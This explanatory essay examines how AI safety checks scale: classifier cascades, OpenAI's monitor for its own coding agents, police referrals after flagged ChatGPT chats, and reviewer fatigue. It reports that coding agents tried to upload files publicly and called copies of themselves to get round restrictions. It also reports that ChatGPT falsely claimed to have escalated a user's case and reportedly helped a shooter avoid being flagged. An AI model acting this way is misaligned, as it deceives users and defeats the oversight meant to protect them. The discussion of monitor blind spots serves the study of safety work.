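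The imaginary service's detector could be a cascade of this kind. Suppose the first check uses 0.02 units of computing power per conversation and sends 5% of conversations to the second, which uses one unit for each. Each check recognises 95% of the real cases that reach it, and the second also flags 2% of the harmless conversations it receives.

| Quantity, per day | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
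| Conversations passed on | 10,000,000 × 5% | 500,000 |
| Cost of the cascade | 10,000,000 × 0.02 + 500,000 × 1 | 700,000 units |
| Cost of the dear check on everything | 10,000,000 × 1 | 10,000,000 units |
| Real cases passed on | 100 × 95% | 95 |
| Real cases flagged | 95 × 95% | about 90 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 499,905 × 2% | about 10,000 |

The service catches the same 90 real cases and raises the same 10,000 false alarms as before, using 7% of the computing power needed to run the more demanding second check on all the traffic. It misses ten real cases, five at each check. Replacing the second check with a perfect one would recover only the five missed there, because the other five never reach it. If the first check recognises a share s₁ of real cases and the second recognises a share s₂ of those that reach it, the cascade catches a share s₁ × s₂, which can never exceed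 s₁.

The service can catch more real cases by sending more conversations to the second check. If it sent 10% of conversations, and the first check then missed two real cases rather than five, the service would flag about three more real cases a day. It would also use another 500,000 units of computing power, a 70% increase. A company short of hardware at busy hours could instead send fewer conversations to the second check. Its users would get faster replies, but the additional missed cases would not appear in the second check's records.

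### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content written in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a design in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply as the model produces it.

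An early prototype of Sharma and colleagues' classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public service. The team then built a version on a smaller model, with a constitution for chemical weapons only. On 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and Pro users, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model it guarded. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

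The refusal figure is small, but it is based on only about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so it affected chemists and chemistry students more than other users. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

A 23.7% overhead is large for a company that is already turning users away. If cost is proportional to computing power, hardware that could serve 10 million conversations a day without the classifiers could serve about 8.1 million (10 / 1.237) with them.

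In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor that uses much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The table shows the computing power each design uses relative to the paper's version of the earlier classifiers, and refusals as a share of live traffic.

| Design | Relative cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
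| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the first check | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the first uses about a third as much computing power per input as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computing power needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Because it used most of the computing power, they looked for a replacement that needed less.

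The first stage of the cascade is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it produces a reply. The probe takes almost no extra compute, so the compute for the whole cascade is close to q × c₂. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and 0.055 is about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving in the paper. When the probe passes on a conversation, the system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's and refuses if the total is too high. Fewer than one in 100 of these conversations ends in a refusal.

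Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment, running the classifiers alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The 0.05% rate includes correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals cannot be higher. The paper contrasts this rate with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but the two come from different tests with different constitutions. In the paper's own comparison, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most of the progress was in using less computation and resisting attacks.

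The 3.5% also needs careful reading because it is a share of the older classifiers' compute, not the guarded model's. If those classifiers still added about 24% to the model's compute, the new system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the systems in the two papers guard different models.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind has built probes for a different danger, requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) apply them to the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not to the replies. Their cascade clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. Only the prompts in between go to a second language model, which is instructed to look for attacks. A harmless prompt that scores above the upper threshold is therefore flagged without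 a second check, whereas Anthropic's cascade runs a second check before every refusal.

The test sets show who is likely to suffer from the errors. The table compares the probe the researchers selected, used alone, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests with very long attachments of code | 1.2% | 0.7% |
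| Short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that turn harmful over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Legitimate security questions are roughly ten times as likely to trigger the probe as ordinary coding requests. This is partly because of how Kramár and colleagues chose to set the threshold. They gave a weight of 50 to errors on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to errors on harmless security questions. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging a security question is acceptable. The error rates come from test sets, several of them synthetic, so they do not measure what share of Gemini's live traffic is refused. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would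 give the imaginary service about 70,000 flags a day, seven times as many as it has now.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. It also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. These two results presumably come from different thresholds, because the cost formula implies that a cascade this cheap could send only about 2% of prompts of average length to Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

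### When a check fires

If a classifier blocks the prompt, the user may get no reply. A check on the reply can cut the text off partway, because the system stops the output as soon as the harm score crosses the threshold. The system cannot reverse that decision, even if the rest of the reply would have been harmless.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 may refuse some higher-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity or require additional checks, and that its safeguards "can occasionally affect legitimate requests". Suspected misuse can also lead to a temporary restriction on an account, of which ChatGPT notifies the user. (Appeals and vetted access are the main ways back for people whom the safeguards wrongly stop.)

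A company could instead pass a flagged request to a weaker model. The user would still get an answer, and the weaker model might be less useful to an attacker. But an innocent user might not realise that a safety check had flagged the request, and so would have no reason to contest it. The model switches described in OpenAI's ChatGPT documentation happen when a user reaches a usage limit. A switch triggered by a safety check could look the same to the user unless the company explained the reason. OpenAI does tell its Pro subscribers that reaching an allowance "does not by itself mean that your account was restricted".

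### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a powerful model to monitor nearly everything done by the coding agents its own staff use. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking that looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the people in charge intended. The monitor receives an agent's whole trajectory, which includes everything in the agent's context, every action it took and its written reasoning. OpenAI claims the monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the remainder comes from bespoke or local setups.

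The monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity for people to examine. OpenAI aims to send more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes. The behaviours the monitor found included trying to upload files to the public internet and agents calling other copies of themselves to get round restrictions. It reported no sabotage or scheming.

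If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, people had to examine at most one trajectory in 20,000. The imaginary service's 20 reviewers, at their usual ten minutes a case, would need 76 years to read 20 million trajectories and about a day and a half to read 1,000. Computers did nearly all the first reading here, which no plausible number of staff could have done, leaving people to judge the alerts.

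The same approach would be much more expensive on a public chatbot. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service. The expense is presumably justified for OpenAI's internal traffic because the volume is small and an agent inside the company could do a lot of harm.

The funnel doesn't show how much misbehaviour the monitor failed to flag. Coverage of 99.9% means that nearly all trajectories passed through the monitor, not that it assessed them correctly. There could be only about 1,000 alerts because the agents rarely misbehaved, because the threshold was high, or because the monitor missed a lot. The 0.1% outside coverage would still be 20,000 trajectories in 20 million, and if these come from unusual setups, they may well carry unusual risks.

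OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, as well as others. This is reassuring about the kinds of incident that employees notice, but it would be weak evidence about the miss rate if there were few reports. With ten reports, for instance, a monitor that misses a quarter of such incidents would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The comparison also leaves out subtler misbehaviour, which employees are least likely to report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has also checked the monitor from outside.

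The 30-minute target covers the time a case takes to reach a reviewer's queue, but not the time it then waits there. An agent can also do a lot of damage in 30 minutes.

The monitor and the agents may also be the same model or closely related ones. They might then have the same blind spots, and a scheming model might not report itself. OpenAI's staff acknowledge this risk and say that several monitors, some of them older models, check each trajectory. This helps to the extent that the monitors make different mistakes. On attempts to obtain weapons information, Cunningham and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a separate classifier worked better than pairing two separate classifiers, and that the probe and classifier made more independent errors. A second language model trained in much the same way may therefore add less protection than the computing power it uses would suggest.

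## What happens to a chatbot conversation flagged as a threat?

When software flags a ChatGPT conversation as a possible threat of violence, OpenAI's staff may ban the user, tell the police, do both or do neither. OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety describes the stages of this process in order, but omits how many cases reach each stage and how long they wait there.

### From detection to the police

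Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools automatically look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then assess the flagged conversation in context, reading the messages around it and looking for patterns in the user's behaviour over time, because a detector may pick up violent language without determining whether the user is writing a thriller or planning an attack. Taken literally, the post implies that a person assesses every flagged conversation, but it doesn't specify when.

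Reading a flagged message in context takes longer than glancing at it alone. OpenAI also limits reviewers' access to user data and has them work in secure systems. These rules protect users but presumably make it harder to add reviewers when flags surge.

A reviewer who sees little danger can dismiss the case, which closes it, or "deprioritize" it. A deprioritized case presumably stays in the queue behind more urgent ones and may wait there indefinitely.

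If the reviewer finds a violation that deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Most bans, including those for violence, involve only OpenAI and the user.

Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm in more detail, assessing the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not specified a target, method and time.

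The post sets no deadline for these steps. The word "immediately" applies only to the ban, once a reviewer has decided on it. OpenAI aims to get severe alerts about its own coding agents to a person within 30 minutes, but it has published no such target for conversations in which a user threatens to kill someone.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI can also alert a user's family. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its system detects possible signs of acute distress. Software sends the notification, but only after human reviewers also see signs of distress. A shortage of reviewers would delay these alerts too, and OpenAI doesn't say how soon parents should expect one.

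The alerts may also fail to arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such failures. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user might need support.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced further measures. OpenAI may also notify parents when it suspends a teenager's account over violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. ChatGPT will be able to end the most serious conversations automatically, and repeated episodes may lead to a temporary suspension. Ending a chat automatically takes no reviewer time, so it will still work when the queue is long, but it doesn't alert anyone outside the company that the user may be dangerous.

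### Two cases

In two reported failures at OpenAI, staff read alarming conversations but the police did not hear about them in time. The two failures probably had different causes.

| | Tumbler Ridge | Teenager who named a date |
|---|---|---|
| When staff read the conversations | About eight months before the attack | After the date he had named |
| Who read them | About a dozen employees | A reviewer |
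| Likely obstacle | The threshold for telling the police | A backlog |
| Would more reviewers have helped? | Not with the decision in June 2025 | Probably |

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some saw a possible real-world threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to contact the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home and six people at the local secondary school.

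A lack of reviewers cannot explain that decision. If each of the dozen employees spent half an hour on the account, they spent six hours in total, enough time for one reviewer at the imaginary service to get through 36 cases. They had the facts but disagreed about what the facts justified. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that the leadership applied a "higher threshold" than the employees who wanted to report her.

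The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* quotes OpenAI's spokeswoman giving the standard as "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who knew the date could have concluded that the risk was not imminent.

In both the plaintiffs' and OpenAI's accounts, someone with the authority to report her chose not to, but the accounts differ on whether this standard decided the case. Lawsuits on behalf of victims claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI denies this. Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, gave evidence to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry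 set up after a teenager murdered three girls in 2024. He said OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning, and that experts on its legal team make these judgment calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. Head Topics, a news aggregator, gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge attack wrong, so its other details may also be unreliable.

It is also uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had once temporarily removed firearms. The chats might have given officers a reason to do more, or might have added little to what they already knew.

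Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 for not alerting the police. OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, according to Mint, an Indian newspaper. The April post on community safety, published a few days after the apology, still requires an imminent and credible risk, so staff presumably apply that standard differently now. The post does not explain the change, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that it never mentions Tumbler Ridge.

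Events after the ban are less clear. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes chats from September 2025 onwards, presumably on that account. She uploaded a photograph of a 35-round magazine she had printed, and ChatGPT called it "super cute". Some weeks later it offered to help her fix the spring. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) says Mother Jones had earlier reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged.

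OpenAI may have failed to find the second account because its detection flagged none of these chats, because a flag went unread for lack of capacity, or because the company had the means to enforce its ban by linking the two accounts and didn't. Only OpenAI's records could show which. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, British Columbia's attorney general announced that the province was suing OpenAI in California and said the company had refused to give the province the chat history. Her party has since lost power, and on 19 November she was still calling on the incoming premier to confirm that the lawsuit would go ahead.

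The second case comes from the Observer, a British newspaper, and its owner, Tortoise Media. A teenager had named a date for an attack, and a reviewer got to his conversations only after that date. A former employee described a months-long backlog and a small team that did not work round the clock.

OpenAI has confirmed the decision in the Tumbler Ridge case, but the evidence for this backlog is much weaker. It comes from a former employee's description, and one late review could happen even in a well-staffed team. Part of the description does fit OpenAI's 2025 statement, quoted by Al-Sibai in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, that "a small team" reviews the conversations of users who are planning to harm others.

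If the description is right, working hours alone could cause dangerous delays. A conversation flagged at 6 p.m. on Friday would wait 63 hours for a team that returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, even if the queue were empty.

A backlog of months doesn't have to delay every case by months. Suppose a team that reads 720 cases a day is 90 days behind, so 64,800 cases are waiting. If 1% of them mention a date in the coming week, the team could read those 648 first, in less than a day. So the order of the queue may have contributed as much to the late review as the number of staff did. That depends on whether OpenAI's software could identify a date as urgent, and whether anyone had set it up to do so.

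### Fifteen a year or two hundred a quarter

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on people familiar with the matter. According to the same report, staff from several departments met to review about ten cases and work out when to make a referral. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy.

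OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. A teenager in Texas spent hours role-playing an attack on his school with ChatGPT, and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. Staff had evidently read both cases closely, so the different outcomes reflect a dispute over the threshold for reporting.

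On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. That is a rate of more than 800 a year, over 26 times the top of the earlier range.

The increase probably reflects a lower threshold at least in part, given that OpenAI says it would now report Van Rootselaar. But more users, better detectors or more reviewers could also have produced it. The two figures may not count the same thing either, since one comes from unnamed insiders and the other from the company. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement gives no earlier quarter for comparison. It also doesn't say which countries' police received the referrals, how many concerned specific people, or how many led to arrests. (OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, without committing itself to particular statistics.)

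Neither number shows how many dangerous users OpenAI misses. If it makes R referrals, a share s of them concern people who really are dangerous, and D is the number of dangerous users, then

miss rate = 1 − sR / D.

OpenAI has published the number of referrals for one quarter, but not how many of them concerned dangerous people or how many dangerous users there were in total. Suppose that 150 of 200 referrals concerned dangerous people. The miss rate, meaning the share of dangerous users who were not referred, could still be almost anything, because it depends on that unknown total.

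| Dangerous users in the quarter | Referred | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 150 | 10 | 6% |
| 300 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 1,350 | 90% |

Knowing the number of flags would make it possible to estimate how many cases OpenAI missed. Suppose there were 100,000 flags in the quarter, and OpenAI thoroughly investigated a random 1,000 of those it had not referred. If two of them should have gone to the police, then so should about 200 of all the unreferred flags, and OpenAI probably missed about 200 out of 350 cases, or 57%. If there were only 10,000 flags, the same result would suggest about 20 missed cases, or 12%. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and neither figure includes dangerous users whom the software never flagged.

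For the same reason, the rise in referrals doesn't show that the miss rate has fallen. If the number of dangerous users on the service had grown faster than the number of correct referrals, the miss rate would have risen.

The Southport Inquiry reviewed a list of more than 30 cases in which AI tools had helped with mass-casualty attacks, according to Head Topics. The list covers eleven models and shows that companies miss some attackers, but it can't show how many attacks their referrals prevented.

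### The privacy case against more referrals

OpenAI's legal team reportedly wanted to give users more privacy, and Altman had expressed similar views internally. The company argues that reporting too many people also does harm, particularly by distressing a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced.

This argument is strong because real attackers are so rare. Suppose 10,000 users describe violence in enough detail to alarm a reviewer, and ten of them will attack someone. If OpenAI reported them all, 9,990 people would get a police visit for something they were never going to do. Investigation can reduce that number a lot, but if investigators narrowed the 10,000 down to 500 and kept eight of the ten attackers, 492 of the 500 visits would still be unfounded.

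An unfounded police visit can do serious harm. The officers may be armed, and the person they visit may be suicidal, psychotic or terrified. After a visit to a teenager who wrote a violent story, his school and neighbours may see him as a potential killer. The user has little chance to explain beforehand, because a warning would defeat the purpose of a referral when the danger is real.

Referrals may also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. Someone frightened by their own anger might tell a chatbot what they would not tell a friend, and ChatGPT is supposed to calm them down and direct them to help. If they expect it to bring the police, they may say nothing or use another service, and OpenAI would lose both the warning and the chance to help. Al-Sibai describes an angry public reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users. That reaction makes the effect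 plausible but doesn't show how many people have stopped confiding in ChatGPT.

In one case, OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to a news report that Rijo summarises. The authorities accused him of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI cites the case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. Depending on whether the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life or led to an innocent man's detention.

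The threshold therefore depends on how bad an unfounded visit is, and also on how likely a justified one is to prevent the harm. Let p be the chance that the user will attack, H the loss from an attack, e the chance that a referral prevents it, and W the loss from an unfounded visit. A referral does more good than harm on average when

e × p × H > (1 − p) × W.

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unfounded visit. If a report always prevents the attack, OpenAI should report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.1%. If a report prevents the attack only one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%. If unfounded visits are also ten times as harmful as first assumed, it rises to about 9%. The 500 users in the example above have an average chance of 1.6%, so OpenAI should report them all under the second set of assumptions but not the third.

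People who agree completely about a user can therefore disagree about whether to call the police. But the privacy argument doesn't justify a backlog. A user loses as much privacy when a reviewer reads their conversation three months late as when a reviewer reads it the same day, and the late reading is much less likely to help anyone.

### What other companies disclose

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals. The ban total doesn't show how many bans involved threats of violence, how long those cases waited or how many Anthropic reported to the police. Anthropic has disclosed the number of flags for AI activity inside the company and how many of those flags people read. OpenAI has not published either figure for threats of violence.

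OpenAI does publish counts of other contacts with the authorities. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests, along with far more reports of child exploitation. Governments make these requests to get information from OpenAI, whereas OpenAI makes referrals to the police on its own initiative, so the 28 emergency requests don't show how many threats it found.

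YouTube, which handles a much larger volume of public content, does not report everything it removes to the police. Alexander Rawle, its head of UK public policy, told the Southport Inquiry that the police would be "inundated" if it referred every instance of hate speech, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. He added that nobody had asked YouTube to do so. The inquiry's barrister was sceptical that the police would not want the information. Rawle's point is plausible for hate speech, most of which is not a plan to attack anyone, but it is a weaker reason for not reporting the much smaller number of cases that reviewers consider dangerous.

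### When ChatGPT claims to have escalated a case

Users sometimes try to alert OpenAI to a case themselves, and ChatGPT has falsely told at least one of them that it had alerted the company. In May 2025 it persuaded Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical vulnerabilities in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The delusion lasted nearly a month. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the full transcript, which is over a million words long.

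When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said that it had manually triggered a moderation flag, in addition to one triggered automatically by his distress. A few hours later he asked for an update, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

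ChatGPT had made all of this up. It had no way to send a conversation for human review, and it couldn't see whether other software had flagged one. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler.

A false claim like this can do more damage than an honest "I can't do that", because a user who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. The case also doesn't appear in any backlog, because nobody queued it. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. He later died in a confrontation with the police, and Adler describes his death as suicide.

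Brooks was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI's support team directly, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. After automated messages, he received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked the company to escalate the case to its safety or legal team, and got a generic message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching excerpts, and got no better response.

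These replies could reflect a shortage of trained staff. Adler is sympathetic, since OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and many support workers aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. But someone replied to Brooks several times, so support staff may also have lacked a clear way to pass a serious report to the right team.

Automated detection might have found the case much earlier. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. But according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company's investigators were at one stage searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations. If that was still true in May 2025, more investigators with the same instructions would not have found Brooks.

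Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and testing regularly whether it describes them honestly. Neither step requires more reviewers, but a working button that sent conversations to a person would, because every user who pressed it would add a case to the queue.

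## Does sending more decisions to human reviewers make AI safer?

Every case added to a queue makes other cases wait, and it may also make the reviewer worse at judging them. Someone who has approved 300 harmless requests in a row may approve the next one without reading it. If review quality falls as the load rises, safety could peak before every decision is escalated, and escalating more beyond that point would let more harm through.

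### A simulated reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied this idea in a small model of a guard for a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. The guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and a person has to approve the rest. Turan tried the guard on 125 actions, many chosen because they are hard to judge, and assigned each outcome a penalty.

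| Turan's label | Actions | Cost if it runs automatically | Cost if a person reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

If the reviewer never makes mistakes, it makes sense under these costs to ask about nearly every action. Sending all 125 actions to a person costs 73, while letting two of the worst actions run costs 100.

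Turan then made the reviewer tire. She catches every dangerous action until she has done C reviews. After that, her chance of catching one at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review after the 25th, and from the 65th onwards she catches only one dangerous action in five. If she has to review all 125 actions, she reviews about half of them at that low catch rate.

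| C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At C = 25, the best guard sends her 80 actions and lets the other 45 run. Some of those 45 are dangerous, but she is less tired when she reaches the ones she does see. (The same decline would help anyone who overloaded reviewers on purpose.)

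Turan acknowledges that the decline in this model is an assumption, and the peak follows directly from it. The reviewer is a formula that nobody has fitted to real people, and one author decided which actions count as dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the actions in three different roles, it called 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious role. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set are dangerous, compared with fewer than one flag in a hundred at the imaginary service. The 64% therefore doesn't indicate how many flags a company should escalate.

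The peak also depends on the order of review. In this model, harmless actions cause the reviewer to let more dangerous ones through only when she sees the harmless ones first. If she could review all 83 dangerous actions first, she would let about 37% of them through at C = 25, and adding the 42 safe ones at the end would not change that share. A company can sort a backlog to put dangerous actions first if its risk scores are good enough. A coding agent stops and waits for an answer at each step, so its user has to review requests in the order they arrive.

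### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents provide the most direct evidence about real people. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates prove little by themselves, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

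A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

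The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports Turan's assumption that performance falls with load, but Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, and these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much reason to be tired. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case tiredness explains only part of the fall.

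Human review added very little to auto mode's classifier. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, up from 89.0% with the classifier alone.

Anthropic ran this study itself and used it to justify a product change. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have mattered less to them than one in their own code. The company also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. If users chose their own mode, the two groups may also have been doing different kinds of work.

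In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which a classifier, instead of the user, reviews Claude Code's actions. In August the company made it the default for new sessions on several plans. The classifier runs its checks in sequence. In the earlier of the two posts on testing, the second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overstepping actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, though the figures for missed actions come from only 52 actions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so people still make some decisions, but far fewer.

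Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Such people may be rare. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative, and the survey did not count harmful approvals. But the fact that many careful code reviewers approved actions without a close look suggests that the approval prompts are part of the problem.

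### Rare targets

Reviewers might miss dangerous cases because of fatigue, but also because such cases are rare. In visual search experiments, people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss it more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible despite their training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

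Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that making targets rare had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from other things, but made people demand much more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, although small studies tended to report bigger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in their experiment with 60 volunteers to mind wandering.

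The rarity of real cases could therefore produce a peak like Turan's even if reviewers never got tired. Suppose a company's 200 most suspicious flags include 100 real cases, and its reviewers miss cases at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. They would catch 93. If the company then sent them another 9,800 flags, all harmless, real cases would make up 1% of the total, and the reviewers would catch only 70. The extra flags would have to contain about 33 real cases for the reviewers to catch 93 again.

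These figures may not transfer well to conversations. The volunteers mostly scanned pictures, whereas a reviewer at the imaginary service spends ten minutes reading a case. The shift in the experiments was also larger when people were told after every image whether they were right, and reviewers seldom find out so quickly. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people begin to count milder examples as targets. A reviewer who sees few real threats might therefore start treating dark jokes as threats, which would lead to more wrongful refusals.

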